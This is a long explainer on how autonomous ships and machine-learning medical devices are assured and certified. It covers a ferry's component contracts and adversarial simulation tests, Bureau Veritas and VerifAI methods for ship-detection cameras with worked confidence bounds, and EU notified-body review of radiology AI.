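Glomsrud and colleagues completed the first four steps for the decision component but only planned the fifth. They were still researching how to choose the test cases, score the results and specify the simulator. They also planned field trials and simulations of the whole ferry. The study therefore produced a hazard analysis, a set of contracts and a list of the evidence needed, but no test results. The contracts for the other components were incomplete, and assumptions about the ferry's surroundings were left for later iterations.

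Software can score a distance requirement automatically, for instance by subtracting the required distance from the shortest distance in each run. Torben had already tested safety distances in this general way for a small high-speed vessel in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*. Other requirements, such as "ample time" and "good seamanship" in the international collision rules, are harder to score. Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025) at DNV report in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* that researchers still struggle to turn such terms into clear test criteria. The DNV researchers expect human testers to check samples of the automated results and investigate odd cases.

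### Thousands of simulated collisions

A separate study, *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries* by Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel, did test an earlier version of the ferry's collision avoidance system in simulation. A learning program steered other boats and added errors to the ferry's tracking data. It earned a reward for causing collisions, and the reward favored more likely ways of causing them. At first the program mostly rammed boats into the stationary ferry. The researchers did not consider this a failure of collision avoidance, so they counted only collisions in which the ferry was moving.

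They then ran 50,000 simulations with each of two versions of the program. The version that had access to the simulator's internals found 4,493 failures, and the version without it found 4,035. In one of the collisions they examined, a boat heading almost due west turned south towards the ferry seven seconds before impact. The boat was moving at 4.6 metres per second and the ferry at 0.7.

These failure rates of 8 to 9 per cent do not predict real accident rates, because the program searched for failures and often made boats behave irrationally. The simulated collision zone also extended at least 22.5 metres from the other boat in every direction. That distance allowed for the size of both vessels and a safety margin, so some "collisions" would have been near misses.

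Vatle and colleagues concluded that the results increase confidence in the ferry's behaviour in a range of situations. This conclusion is hard to accept without a count of the failures that involved boats behaving plausibly. The tests did reveal specific weaknesses, such as a tracker that updated only every four seconds when nearby boats could turn in much less time.

### Where the argument can fail

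The swerving boat also exposes a gap in the contracts. The simulated ferry had a top speed of 1.2 metres per second and could not leave its path, so it could not escape a fast boat whose skipper was determined to hit it. Its distance guarantee must therefore depend on an assumption about how other boats behave. If the contract assumes that they hold a fairly steady course, the sudden turn falls outside it, but if it allows such turns, the ferry broke its guarantee. The published contract refers only to behaviour "relevant for the location", which leaves it unclear whether sudden turns are included.

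McGeorge and Glomsrud offer two questions for finding such weaknesses. For each contract, the assessor asks whether the guarantee could fail even if all the assumptions hold. For each link, the assessor asks whether one component's guarantee could hold while the assumption that depends on it is false. These questions work well for assumptions that someone has written down, but the researchers concede that finding the missing ones requires strong and objective knowledge of the technology, which comes only from assuring the whole system.

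Some behaviour may fall outside every contract. The international collision rules rely more on changes of course than on changes of speed, and Vatle and colleagues acknowledge that the ferry's planner does not fully follow them. The ferry could keep its distance and still confuse a skipper who expects it to turn. Vasanthan and colleagues warn about such confusion between human crews and autonomous ships, but none of the published contracts guarantees that the ferry will behave predictably to others. A stationary boat in its path could also make the ferry wait indefinitely, which would strand the passengers without violating the distance guarantee.

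McGeorge and Glomsrud reply that contracts were never meant to reveal such problems by themselves. Assessors also need a model of which part of the system decides what, and they should add guarantees at higher levels where necessary. Their example is a robotaxi, which can protect its passengers and still obstruct an ambulance, so it also needs a city-level guarantee that it will stay out of emergency lanes. This remedy is sensible once someone has noticed the problem, but in the robotaxi example, many incidents with emergency services had already occurred.

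The simulator may also differ from real conditions. Vatle and colleagues simulated calm water without wind and ignored rolling and pitching. Glomsrud and colleagues propose deriving the simulator's requirements from the contract's assumptions and testing each part of the simulator separately. This makes the simulator easier to check, but it could omit any effect missing from the assumptions, such as the wake of a passing boat. Trials on the water are therefore needed to check both the assumptions and the simulator. A follow-on project, SIMPLEX, set out to develop ways to validate simulators for the same ferry, and the Research Council of Norway describes their accuracy as critically important.

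### When a guarantee is only statistical

An engineer can't promise that a learned component such as a camera model will detect every boat, only that it will miss few of them under stated conditions. McGeorge and Glomsrud therefore write this uncertainty into the guarantee. The assessor then uses a model of the whole system to calculate how the uncertainties of the parts affect the distance the ferry keeps. Confidence in the argument is separate, and they prefer not to express it as a number because they see no objective way to choose one.

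A statistical guarantee requires a lot of testing. If a ferry completes 10,000 independent simulated crossings without a failure, a standard calculation gives 99.9 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.07 per cent, or one in 1,450 crossings. At the pace of the Trondheim trial, the ferry could still fail about once every 11 weeks.

DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes how to learn more from each test. Testers first use a statistical model to find the conditions in which failures seem likely, then test those conditions more often than they occur in normal operation. To correct for this, they give each result the weight p/q, where p is the probability of the situation in normal operation and q is its probability in the test programme. A situation that is a hundred times more likely in testing than in operation therefore counts for a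 hundredth as much. Testers also draw some cases from normal operation to keep the weights from becoming too large. If half the cases come from there, no weight can exceed 2.

The method gives an upper limit on the failure rate at a chosen level of confidence. DNV tried it on simulated cruise control and a simulated drone, where it gave tighter limits than ordinary random testing. DNV has not published such a result for the ferry. It stresses that the limit holds only if the simulator is realistic and the assumed operating conditions are right. A precise failure rate for the ferry would therefore depend on how well its developers know the canal and the people who use it.

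### Continuous assurance

Even a sound argument can become outdated when a developer retrains a model or a ferry moves to another canal. In a position paper published in March, DNV (2026) called one-time assurance insufficient for AI. The paper builds on four foundations: a model of the whole system, a modular approach to risk, arguments that link claims to evidence, and assurance that continues as the system changes, including real-time monitoring and regular updates to the evidence. Christian Agrell, DNV's programme director for AI assurance, argues that industry can adapt established risk management methods rather than start from zero.

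DNV's *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, the company's summary of the paper, proposes combining these methods with the tools that developers already use to train, release and monitor models. An update or a detected problem would prompt a review of the affected claims. Contracts between components could reduce how much needs review. If a developer replaces the ferry's tracker and the new one still meets the guarantee in its contract, the argument for the planner can stay as it is.

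This saving depends on how precisely the guarantee describes the tracker's errors. A retrained tracker could keep the same average accuracy but start to miss kayaks instead of buoys. If the guarantee covers only the average, the planner's argument would still appear to hold even though the risks had changed. A guarantee with a separate error limit for each type of obstacle would reveal the change.

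Regulation does not yet require this much checking. Vasanthan and colleagues point out that current rules make manufacturers consider design changes but do not explicitly require new software tests.

DNV has a commercial interest in continuous assurance. Its investment arm funds start-ups that work on trust in AI, according to *Shaping the future of AI assurance*, DNV's article on the launch of the position paper. The article attributes the failure of 95 per cent of industrial AI pilots to a lack of trust but cites no source for the figure.

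### No public certificate

As of December 2026, no audit, certificate or statement of conformity under DNV-RP-0671 appears to be public. DNV may have done such work privately, since its customers normally own the results.

Zeabuz has put a commercial ferry, MF Estelle, into service in Stockholm. It launched in June 2023, three months before DNV published its recommended practice. According to Offshore Energy, the Swedish Transport Agency was responsible for the final approval of the ferry's autonomous technology.

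## How a ship-detection camera would be assessed

An autonomous ferry can keep a safe distance from other boats only if its sensors locate them accurately. Most products on the market rely mainly on a camera and a trained model to do this. *BAnA* (Koch, Stach and colleagues, 2024), a study for the German maritime agency, reviewed 26 maritime AI products, including HiNAS. All 26 detect ships, and 25 use optical cameras. *BAnA* also found that procedures for testing and approving such systems were still missing, although failing to detect a ship in fog can have serious consequences.

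Two published methods could fill this gap. The classification society Bureau Veritas recommends assessing a learned system from documents its maker and operator submit. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Center for Maritime Logistics and Services (Fraunhofer CML) in Hamburg proposed that a public authority test the camera without examining how it works, by showing it images its maker has never used and counting its mistakes.

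### Eighteen documents

Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), which has the reference number NI692, is a guidance note, so it contains recommendations and not class rules. It divides the work between a provider, who develops the system, and a deployer, who adapts, operates and supervises it. One company may be both. Between them they submit eighteen documents:

| Subject | Documents |
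|---|---|
| Operational description | 1. Operational context; 2. Functional analysis; 3. Human oversight and automation; 4. Roles and responsibilities |
| Risk management | 5. Risk assessment; 6. Mitigation layers; 7. Bias assessment; 8. Impact assessment; 9. Reassessment of risk, bias and impact |
| Data | 10. Collection; 11. Preprocessing |
| Model development | 12. Design; 13. Evaluation |
| System development | 14. Validation; 15. Technical environment; 16. Implementation |
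| Operation | 17. Monitoring; 18. Maintenance |

For a ship-detection camera, the documents on data may be the most revealing. They state where the images came from, who labelled them and what biases the developer already knows about. In NI692's running example, one dataset contains 50,000 labelled images, mostly taken in daylight, and another contains few small vessels. These gaps would lead an assessor to ask how well the camera detects fishing boats at night. The documents should also show that no training image appears in the test data. Such an overlap, called data leakage, makes a model look better than it is, because it is being tested on images it was trained on.

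The provider then evaluates the model and reports its scores. The deployer validates the whole system with real operating data. This validation includes trials under the expected conditions and tests of whether an operator can stop the system. In the sample report, every control function must respond within one second.

Bureau Veritas reads these reports, but NI692 describes no test that Bureau Veritas staff would run or witness. A surveyor who followed only NI692 would therefore see less testing than one who attends the factory test of conventional steering software.

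NI692 also excludes language models, software that follows fixed rules, uses of AI that EU law bans, and cyber security, for which Bureau Veritas has separate rules. For a camera, the most important exclusion is the integration of machine-learning systems into larger systems. The deployer should test whether the camera is compatible with the equipment around it, but the assessment does not establish whether a ship is safe when the camera feeds its autopilot. Showing that it is safe requires a further argument, such as the contracts between components that DNV researchers wrote for a ferry. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the guidance's own example, a complete navigation system with radar, cameras and route planning.

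### Who acts and who watches

The third document states how much the system may do by itself. NI692 has five degrees of automation, shown here with invented examples for a camera:

| Degree | What the system may do | A ship-detection camera at this degree |
|---|---|---|
| A0, human operated | Performs no actions; people control all operations | Sorts recorded images after the voyage |
| A1, human directed | Gives analyses, forecasts or recommendations | Draws a box around a ship on the officer's screen |
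| A2, human delegated | Carries out decisions that the operator has approved | Proposes a lower speed and sets it once the officer agrees |
| A3, human supervised | Acts without approval but always informs the operator | Slows the ship and tells the officer |
| A4, full automation | Acts without approval and informs the operator only in an emergency | Slows the ship without telling anyone |

A second scale describes human oversight. At H1 a person starts each action. At H2 the system starts it, while a person monitors and can step in. At H3 nobody monitors continuously, but a person can still intervene in real time. At H4 people intervene only after an incident. The deployer assigns a degree from each scale to every task and can use a grid to check that the two degrees are compatible.

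These degrees affect how good the camera has to be. If a box is missing from the screen at A1, the officer may still see the ship through the window or on the radar. At A3, the officer may rely on the system to raise the alarm, so a missed ship could go unnoticed for longer.

An assessor would also have to resolve a conflict between the oversight scale and another recommendation. Bureau Veritas recommends that operators be able to halt or override the system at any time, but the scale's table defines H4 as a level at which people have no control over the system. A deployer who implemented H4 as defined would therefore break the recommendation.

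### Operable in fog, or only in clear air

The first document, the operational context, defines where and when the system should work. It has three parts: a general description of the system's purpose, an operational envelope, and an operational design domain with the conditions for safe use. The envelope includes four states:

- In the *normal* state, the system works as intended within its design domain.
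- In the *degraded* state, a fault or bad weather impairs it, but it can continue without immediate risk. Heavy rain on the camera is one example.
- In the *fall-back* state, the system has left its envelope, and safeguards bring it to a condition of minimum risk, for instance by handing control to the crew.
- In the *contingency* state, those safeguards have failed, and an emergency plan takes over.

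Bureau Veritas fills in all three parts for its example ship, and the results conflict. The table for the envelope describes the system as "operable in rain, fog, and moderate storms" and rules out only zero visibility, such as heavy fog. The table for the design domain lists visibility greater than 2 nautical miles among the environmental conditions "to be met for operating the ML system". Meteorologists define fog as visibility below one kilometre, or just over half a nautical mile, so under the second table the system should not operate in any fog.

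The 2-mile limit is a condition for operating the system, with no exception for reduced performance. Treating fog as a degraded state, in which the system still runs but less reliably, could reconcile the tables. A deployer who meant to allow this would have to write it down, along with the visibility at which the crew must take over.

Darkness poses a similar problem in the same example, because the envelope includes night and low light, but the model is described as less accurate in low light and its training images were mostly taken in daylight. An assessor can find this mismatch by comparing the first document with the tenth and twelfth, which different people may have written months apart.

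These tables describe no real product, so the mistake did no harm. But if such a conflict can go unnoticed in a certifier's own 37-page guidance, it can easily go unnoticed in a much longer submission from a manufacturer. On a real ship, an officer who had read only the first table might leave the system on in fog, while one who had read the second would switch it off. After a collision, the maker and the shipowner could each cite the table that supported their case.

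Bureau Veritas warns on its web page *Maritime Machine Learning Systems* that a vision system trained only on images from ideal weather may perform poorly in fog, in storms or at night.

### When the assessment has to be repeated

NI692 lists five changes after which Bureau Veritas may want a new assessment of risk, bias and impact:

- the data become more sensitive
- the system becomes more complex
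- new regulations apply
- the operating environment changes
- performance declines significantly

The deployer also proposes how often to repeat the assessment and can add triggers, such as the use of a new data source.

After retraining or any other update, the deployer should document the change, evaluate the new model and validate the system again. The deployer needs a new approval only if the change affects the operational context, so it could replace the entire detection model without one if the conditions of use stayed the same.

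One of the sample maintenance reports shows why those conditions must be clear. It records installing a new detection model that should find small vessels more reliably at night and in moderate fog. If the system was already approved for fog, this is routine maintenance. If it required 2 miles of visibility, using it in fog would change its operational context and require a new approval. Because the two tables contradict each other, the deployer can treat the update as routine maintenance, which is cheaper than seeking a new approval.

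Bureau Veritas (2026) announced an approval in principle for GAMA, AI navigation software from Greenroom Robotics that combines sensor data and steers a vessel by itself. The society assessed the design under NI641, its guidelines for autonomous shipping. The announcement does not mention NI692 or give a detection rate.

### Why the existing EU procedures did not fit

The alternative method comes from *VerifAI*, a study by Koch, Stach and colleagues that the German transport ministry funded for the Federal Maritime and Hydrographic Agency (BSH), which tests and approves ship equipment. *VerifAI* first examines whether existing EU procedures could deal with a learned system. It draws on research up to August 2022, and its findings do not represent the BSH's official views.

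Under the EU's Marine Equipment Directive, a notified body checks equipment using standard procedures called modules. For a mass-produced item, it examines the design under module B. It then checks the manufacturer's production system under module D, the quality assurance of the finished product under module E, or the products themselves under module F. For a one-off item, it checks the individual unit under module G.

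Koch and colleagues found that the regulation that lists marine equipment and its test standards had no category for AI-based systems. The International Maritime Organization had set performance requirements for radar but not for cameras, which all 18 products in the researchers' market survey used. Koch and colleagues also concluded that the methods in modules B, D, E, F and G were unsuitable for learned models.

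They state this second conclusion without working through the modules one by one, but part of the problem is that Modules D, E and F mainly check that each unit matches the approved design. Every copy of a trained model is identical, so a thousand units of a poor detector would all pass. The design examination would have to reveal the poor performance, but the examiner had no standard to compare it with.

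The missing standard may therefore have been the larger obstacle. The certification of ZOE, the man-overboard detector, suggests that a conventional procedure can work once someone has set the required figure. A separate module would still be useful, because it could also specify where the test images come from and when to repeat the test.

Koch and colleagues called their addition module K. It would apply to the learned parts of a product and leave the existing modules unchanged. BSH and Fraunhofer CML presented the study in *Autonome Schifffahrt* (2023), where they confirmed that no procedure existed for testing navigation equipment with AI and described the recommendations as a basis for discussion. Stach, Koch and colleagues summarised the study in *VerifAI*, a 2024 journal article with two BSH employees among its authors. They still presented module K as a proposal, and they expected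 the EU's AI Act to apply to such equipment mainly through changes to the marine directive.

### Three audits of an invented camera

The study demonstrates module K on a fictitious product. A camera on the foremast takes 15 images a second, and software marks the ships in them and displays their bearings. According to its data sheet, the product recognises 95 per cent of ships and mistakes fewer than 5 per cent of other objects for ships. It is meant only for cargo ships, in daylight and clear visibility, when the ship carrying it rolls no more than 5 degrees.

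In the *preliminary audit*, the authority confirms that the product contains AI and that the manufacturer has divided it into components that can be tested separately. In the camera, one component finds ships and the other calculates their bearings. The manufacturer must define the operational design domain of each component, giving a permitted range for every input and describing what happens outside that range. The manufacturer also proposes how to measure performance and what the passing score should be, and the authority reviews both.

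In the *main audit*, the authority checks which regulations apply, obtains test data and runs the components. The components must meet their success criteria throughout the design domain and should produce no output outside it. The authority would therefore also show this camera images of fog and expect no detections. But the two tables from NI692 conflict, so the authority could not decide whether a detection in fog was a success or a failure. The contradiction would have to be resolved before the test could begin.

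The authority ends the main audit by setting the conditions for a *repeat audit*. It could require one after a fixed period, because ships and their surroundings change even when the model doesn't. A new camera would require a repeat audit. So would retraining the model to recognise buoys, and that audit would also have to confirm that the model still recognises ships. After other software updates, the authority would decide whether a simpler check was enough. It could limit the repeat audit to the components that the change affects.

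The method applies only to *frozen* models, which stop learning after training. Koch and colleagues argue that certifying a model that continues to learn would be meaningless. Bureau Veritas, however, includes such models in NI692 and recommends that a qualified person supervise them continuously.

### Testing without looking inside

Throughout the audits, the authority tests each component as a black box, as suppliers of ordinary ship software already do under class rules. Koch and colleagues justify this on the practical grounds that manufacturers want to keep their technology secret and that an authority would struggle to keep up if it had to understand every new type of model.

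This approach suits a ship detector because the task is narrow and an examiner can check whether an image contains a ship. The test also doesn't rely on the manufacturer to report its own results honestly, whereas a document review largely does.

But a black-box test reveals little about why a component succeeds. A detector that has learned to recognise ships partly by their wakes might pass a test with moving ships and then miss one at anchor. A reviewer who saw in the data documents that the training images contained hardly any anchored ships could ask for a test that included them. The authority in the VerifAI study also receives a description of the training data, so its method includes some document review. NI692 does not provide for an independent test.

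The result depends heavily on the images the authority uses for testing. Koch and colleagues insist that the manufacturer must not have used them in development, because the model could then do well on them without doing as well on new images. They therefore advise against public datasets, which the manufacturer may have used. The authority could record its own images, alter existing ones or generate artificial ones. The study includes samples from the image generator DALL-E 2, such as a fleet on the horizon during a storm.

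The researchers assume that a mixture of real and altered images makes a better test than either real or artificial images alone. Their evidence comes from training, where altered images improved models more than purely artificial ones did, so it does not show that altered images are good for testing. A detector may do well because artificial ships are easier to recognise than real ones, or fail because the images have flaws that no real photograph has. The authority would need to compare results on artificial and real images before relying on the artificial ones.

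The manufacturer also sees sample test data before the audit and can object if they differ from what it expected. This can prevent an unfair test, such as one that uses images from the wrong type of lens. But it also lets the manufacturer argue against difficult images and prepare for the kind of test it will face. The authority could limit these risks by showing only a few samples and recording every image it removes after an objection.

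The BSH has some of the means to run such a test. It runs an accredited laboratory for marine equipment and has suggested it could one day validate AI systems in its ship simulator. It has also built a collision-avoidance dataset from the German Bight, Dutch waters and the English Channel. According to Deutsche Flagge's *Maritime Data Challenge*, the agency invited developers to a contest based on these data in spring 2026. Under the study's rule, data that developers have already worked with should not serve as the test, though the dataset may help them build better products.

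### What 1,250 images can show

To show how the authority might score the ship detector, Koch and colleagues made up results for 1,250 images. They arranged them in a confusion matrix, a table that compares the detector's answers with the truth:

| | Detector reports a ship | Detector reports no ship |
|---|---|---|
| Ship present | 980 (hits) | 4 (misses) |
| No ship present | 1 (false alarm) | 265 (correct rejections) |

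The detector missed 4 of the 984 ships, a miss rate of about 0.41 per cent. It passes easily, because the 95 per cent recognition rate on its data sheet allows up to 49 misses.

A certificate has to cover ships that the detector has not yet encountered, and its test result may have been partly luck. An upper confidence bound on the miss rate allows for this. If the 984 cases are independent, the one-sided 95 per cent bound is about 0.93 per cent. If the true miss rate were higher, a test would produce four or fewer misses less than one time in twenty. The authority could therefore certify a miss rate below 1 per cent under the tested conditions, but not the observed 0.41 per cent.

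The study compares the observed score with the pass mark without allowing for chance. A detector that missed 49 of the 984 ships would pass, although its true miss rate could easily be above 5 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below 5 per cent, a detector could miss no more than about 37.

The bound of 0.93 per cent also depends on the images being independent. Koch and colleagues do not specify how the images in their example were taken. If they were consecutive frames from the product's own camera, at 15 a second, all 1,250 would cover 83 seconds. The 984 images with a ship might then show a single vessel for about 66 seconds, in one kind of light and against one stretch of sea. From those images, an assessor could certify only that the detector had found that vessel on that occasion.

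How much the four misses matter, at a rate of 0.41 per cent, also depends on whether the images were consecutive frames. If the detector lost one ship for four consecutive frames, or about a quarter of a second, the misses would hardly matter. If the 984 images showed 984 different ships on different days, the detector missed one ship in 246, perhaps including one on a collision course.

At 15 images a second, one false alarm in 266 images without a ship would mean about one every 18 seconds on an empty sea. If the data sheet's limit of 5 per cent applied to each image, it would allow 45 false alarms a minute. A real product would probably alert the crew only after detecting an object in several frames, so the authority should test the alarms that reach the crew as well as the results for single images.

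### Thirty thousand encounters

The encounter is a more useful unit for the test than the single image. In each encounter, a ship comes into view and the detector either reports it in time or doesn't. Two ships closing at a combined 30 knots cover 2 nautical miles in four minutes. The camera takes 3,600 images in that time, but they should count as one case because they all come from the same encounter.

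With this way of counting, it takes a lot of evidence to show that a miss rate is low. An authority might want to show that a detector misses fewer than 1 ship in 10,000. A detector that missed exactly 1 in 10,000 would have a (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ chance of getting through *n* independent encounters without a miss, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 30,000. Supporting the claim with 95 per cent confidence would therefore require about 30,000 encounters with no misses, or about 47,000 with one.

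A ship that met 50 others a day would take 600 days to collect 30,000 encounters. A hundred ships could collect them in six days, but many of those encounters would involve the same routes and weather, so they would not be fully independent. Someone would also have to identify the vessels the camera missed. Radar and the radio signals that larger ships send out can reveal many of them, but these methods are least reliable for small wooden or plastic boats, which may also be hard to detect with a camera.

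*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes how the Austrian certifier TÜV AUSTRIA audits AI. TÜV AUSTRIA requires a precise statistical definition of the conditions in which the system will work, a minimum performance level that depends on the risk, and a statistical test on independent samples from those conditions. Common faults in its audits so far have included data leakage and inadequate definitions of the conditions. Either fault could make a ship detector's test score misleading, even if the test used many images.

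The invented test of 1,250 images could therefore support a modest certificate for a camera that helps an officer keep lookout in daylight, provided the images came from separate encounters. It could not support a claim that the camera can replace the lookout, unless missing nearly one ship in a hundred were acceptable.

### Who sets the pass mark

In both methods, the company under assessment first proposes the criteria its system must meet. In NI692, the deployer defines acceptable scores for the system in operation. These scores should be justifiable and "as stringent as possible". Bureau Veritas may question or reject them, and it suggests that a maximum error rate of 0.3 may not be strict enough. In the VerifAI study, the manufacturer proposes the success criteria and the authority reviews them. If a standard already exists for a similar component, the manufacturer's criteria must be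 at least as strict.

Such proposals can be less demanding than they sound. A sample evaluation in NI692 sets the minimum accuracy at 0.90, where accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. On the 1,250 images, this would allow 125 errors. If all of them were misses, the detector would overlook 125 of the 984 ships, or about one in eight, and still pass. Missed ships and false alarms lower accuracy equally, so a pass mark for a ship detector should limit the two separately.

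This arrangement carries the same risk as DNV's joint work with Avikus on the requirements for HiNAS Control. A manufacturer can propose a passing score that its product has already reached in the manufacturer's own tests, and a reviewer who has seen only one such product will struggle to tell whether a better score was possible.

Koch and colleagues recommend that the BSH work with other test institutions on international standards for both the measurements and the pass marks. With a common pass mark, shipowners could compare products, and examiners would not have to negotiate with each manufacturer. The pass mark would have to vary with the camera's role. Under TÜV AUSTRIA's principle of tying minimum performance to risk, a camera could miss more ships at A1, where an officer is also keeping watch, than at A3, where the ship acts on the camera's output without waiting for approval.

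## How notified bodies review medical devices that use machine learning

Hospitals in the EU have used medical products that rely on learned software for years, whereas authorities have no settled procedure for ship cameras that rely on it. CAD4TB, which looks for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, has been on the market since 2014, according to *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, a 2024 study of what vendors disclose about their products. Notified bodies therefore have more experience with learned software in medicine than in any other field. They assess medical software under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which replaced an older directive in May 2021.

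### From risk class to certificate

Suppose a company sells software that examines chest X-rays and marks possible findings, such as a nodule or a collapsed lung, for a radiologist who still reads every image. The company first has to work out the product's risk class. The MDR has four classes, and its Rule 11 assigns software to them:

| What the software is for | Class |
|---|---|
| Information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
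| The same, where a decision may cause serious deterioration of health or a surgical intervention | IIb |
| The same, where a decision may cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitoring of bodily processes | IIa, or IIb for vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger |
| Anything else | I |

The chest software belongs at least in class IIa. If trusting the software could lead a radiologist to overlook a collapsed lung, and the patient could become seriously ill as a result, it belongs in class IIb. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* lists 14 radiology products in class IIb, including Annalise Enterprise CXR, which checks chest X-rays for 124 findings so that radiologists can read urgent images first.

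A product's class determines whether anyone outside the company examines it, because makers of class I software certify it themselves. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) found in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* that similar chest X-ray products held different classes under the older directive, and that 32 of the 100 products they studied were in class I. Rule 11 moves most such software into the classes that need a notified body.

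For the chest software, now in class IIb, the usual procedure has six steps:

1. The company applies to a notified body designated for this kind of software. The body checks that the application is complete, and the two sign a contract.
2. Auditors examine the company's quality management system, which covers how it develops, tests and changes its software and how it handles complaints.
3. Reviewers read the technical documentation, including the specification, the risk analysis and the test results.
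4. They also review the clinical evaluation, the company's analysis of evidence that the product is safe and benefits patients.
5. After a final internal review, the body decides whether to issue a certificate, which lasts at most five years.
6. The body audits the company at least once a year. It must also arrive unannounced at least once every five years, a safeguard against frauds like that of the French implant maker PIP, which hid its unapproved silicone from auditors.

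In classes IIa and IIb, the notified body reads the technical documentation for only a representative sample of a company's devices. A company with several similar products can therefore obtain a quality management system certificate that covers all of them before anyone outside the company has read every file. This certificate provides more assurance than an ordinary one because reviewers have also examined some product files, but a hospital cannot assume that they examined the file for the product it is buying.

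### What the reviewers want to know

Notified bodies have published the questions they ask about machine-learning software. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024) is a 28-page questionnaire from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, and IG-NB, its German counterpart. It covers a product from its intended use to its withdrawal from the market.

Many of the questions concern data. The maker of the chest software should justify the number of images it used and show that they represent the intended patients, if necessary by comparing them with official statistics or disease registries. It should explain who labelled the images, how it checked their competence and how it ensured they remained "capable and willing" throughout the work. If a tired radiologist labelled the last thousand images carelessly, the model would learn those mistakes.

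The maker should also document how it kept test images out of training. Team-NB and IG-NB want results in a confusion table like the one in the VerifAI study, broken down by features of the data where that makes sense. An overall figure could hide a higher rate of missed nodules in women or on images from portable machines. The maker should examine the cases on which the model did especially well or badly, and explain why it did not choose a simpler model that is easier to interpret.

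Usability tests should establish whether users check the software's results or trust them blindly. The clinical evaluation should show that the device delivers the expected benefit and that evidence from one group of patients applies to another. The manufacturer should compare its software with methods that do not use AI and show that the benefit outweighs any added risk.

These are good questions, and several would expose the faults that TÜV AUSTRIA reported from its own audits, such as data leakage. But they have no set pass marks. The maker derives its performance criteria from the intended use and the state of the art, and the reviewer judges whether those criteria are strict enough. Team-NB and IG-NB direct their requirements at the maker's processes, not the product, and do not claim that the list is complete or mandatory. Five of the eight questions on labelling cite no law or standard,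 so a maker could reasonably ask where the obligation came from.

Notified bodies also mainly review documents, which is closer to Bureau Veritas's guidance than to the hidden test images that Koch and colleagues proposed for ships. A notified body may ask for further tests, but to run its own it would need X-rays that the maker has never seen, with reliable labels and a legal basis for using patients' data. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists the supply of such independent datasets and lawful, secure access to the makers' own data as the two critical challenges for notified bodies.

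### Updates and models that keep learning

A maker must validate its software before selling it, and the notified body assesses the evidence. This process suits a locked, or frozen, model. According to Team-NB and IG-NB, notified bodies do not currently consider devices that learn in use "certifiable" unless the maker keeps them within the limits of the original validation. This position falls between that of Koch and colleagues, who considered certification of such models meaningless, and that of Bureau Veritas, which accepts them under supervision.

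In practice, this probably allows very little learning. Chest-imaging software could adjust its alert threshold to each hospital if the maker had tested the whole range of thresholds beforehand. Software that retrained itself every night on the hospital's images would be much harder to defend, because each new version would go into use untested.

Most makers retrain a locked model themselves and release it as an update. If the change in performance exceeds a threshold, it may count as significant and require a new conformity assessment before release. Team-NB and IG-NB do not put a number on the threshold, and Team-NB concedes that "significant change" has no formal legal definition and has led to disputes. A dispute could arise if, for example, a retrained model found 93 per cent of nodules, up from 90, but 85 per cent of rib fractures, down from 88. The maker could call this a minor improvement,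 while a reviewer could see a new risk for patients with fractures.

Under the EU's AI Act, due to apply to these devices from August 2028, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the maker planned it and described it in the original assessment. A maker may therefore benefit from specifying in advance which data it will add, how it will test the new model and which scores must not fall.

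Review times matter more for software than for most devices. From February 2027, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) will limit how long notified bodies can take to review substantial changes. They will have 30 days to decide whether a change needs further assessment, 90 days to carry out that assessment and 20 days to amend the certificate. The total is 140 days, not counting pauses while the maker answers questions. A company that retrained its model every three months and needed the full procedure each time would have the next version ready before the notified body had approved the last one.

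A locked model can also perform worse without any update, for instance when a hospital replaces its X-ray machines. Team-NB and IG-NB therefore ask how the maker will find out whether images in the field still resemble the training data, and how large a drop in performance will prompt it to act. The notified body can check at the yearly audit whether the maker has followed its plan.

### What the published evidence measures

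The best figures on the evidence behind certified medical AI come from two reviews of radiology products with a CE mark, the label a device needs for sale in the EU. Van Leeuwen and colleagues did the first, and Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) repeated it with data up to March 2023 under the same title, *Artificial intelligence in radiology*. Both teams searched the PubMed database for vendor and product names and checked vendors' websites for more papers.

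| | Data to 2020 | Data to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 100 | 173 |
| Products with at least one peer-reviewed paper | 36% | 66% |
| Products with evidence of an effect on diagnosis, treatment, patients or costs | 18% | 31% |
| Papers independent of the vendor | 49% of 237 | 45% of 421 newer papers |
| Papers with a prospective design | 19% | 16% |

Both teams graded the papers on a six-level scale. Level 1 covers technical feasibility, and level 2 covers the accuracy of the software on its own. At level 3, researchers test whether radiologists diagnose better with the software than without it. Levels 4 to 6 cover treatment, patients' health and costs. Not every product needs evidence from the highest levels. Van Leeuwen and colleagues point out that accuracy may be enough for software that takes a measurement a radiologist would otherwise take by hand.

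The improvement is real but smaller than the rise from 36 to 66 per cent suggests. A single feasibility paper is enough to put a product in the second row, and vendors were involved in more than half of the newer papers. Time on the market explains part of the rise. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with a paper rose from 39 to 81 per cent. The second count also excluded discontinued products, which may have raised the overall share if weak products were more likely to be discontinued.

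Neither review measures how well notified bodies do their work. The MDR requires clinical evidence for every product, but Antonissen and colleagues note that the files are confidential, so a product's lack of a published paper doesn't show whether its file was good or poor. Many of the products in the first review had no such file, because their makers had certified them in class I. Others still hold certificates under the older directive. In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a survey funded by the European Commission, 22 of 52 notified bodies reported that fewer than a quarter of their clients with such certificates had moved all the relevant devices to the new rules.

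The reviews show that hospitals can find out little about a product before they buy it. Even the statement of its intended use, on which its risk class depends, can be hard to get. *How AI should be used in radiology* reports that vendors who were asked in 2022 to supply or confirm these statements gave no answer for 46 of 203 products.

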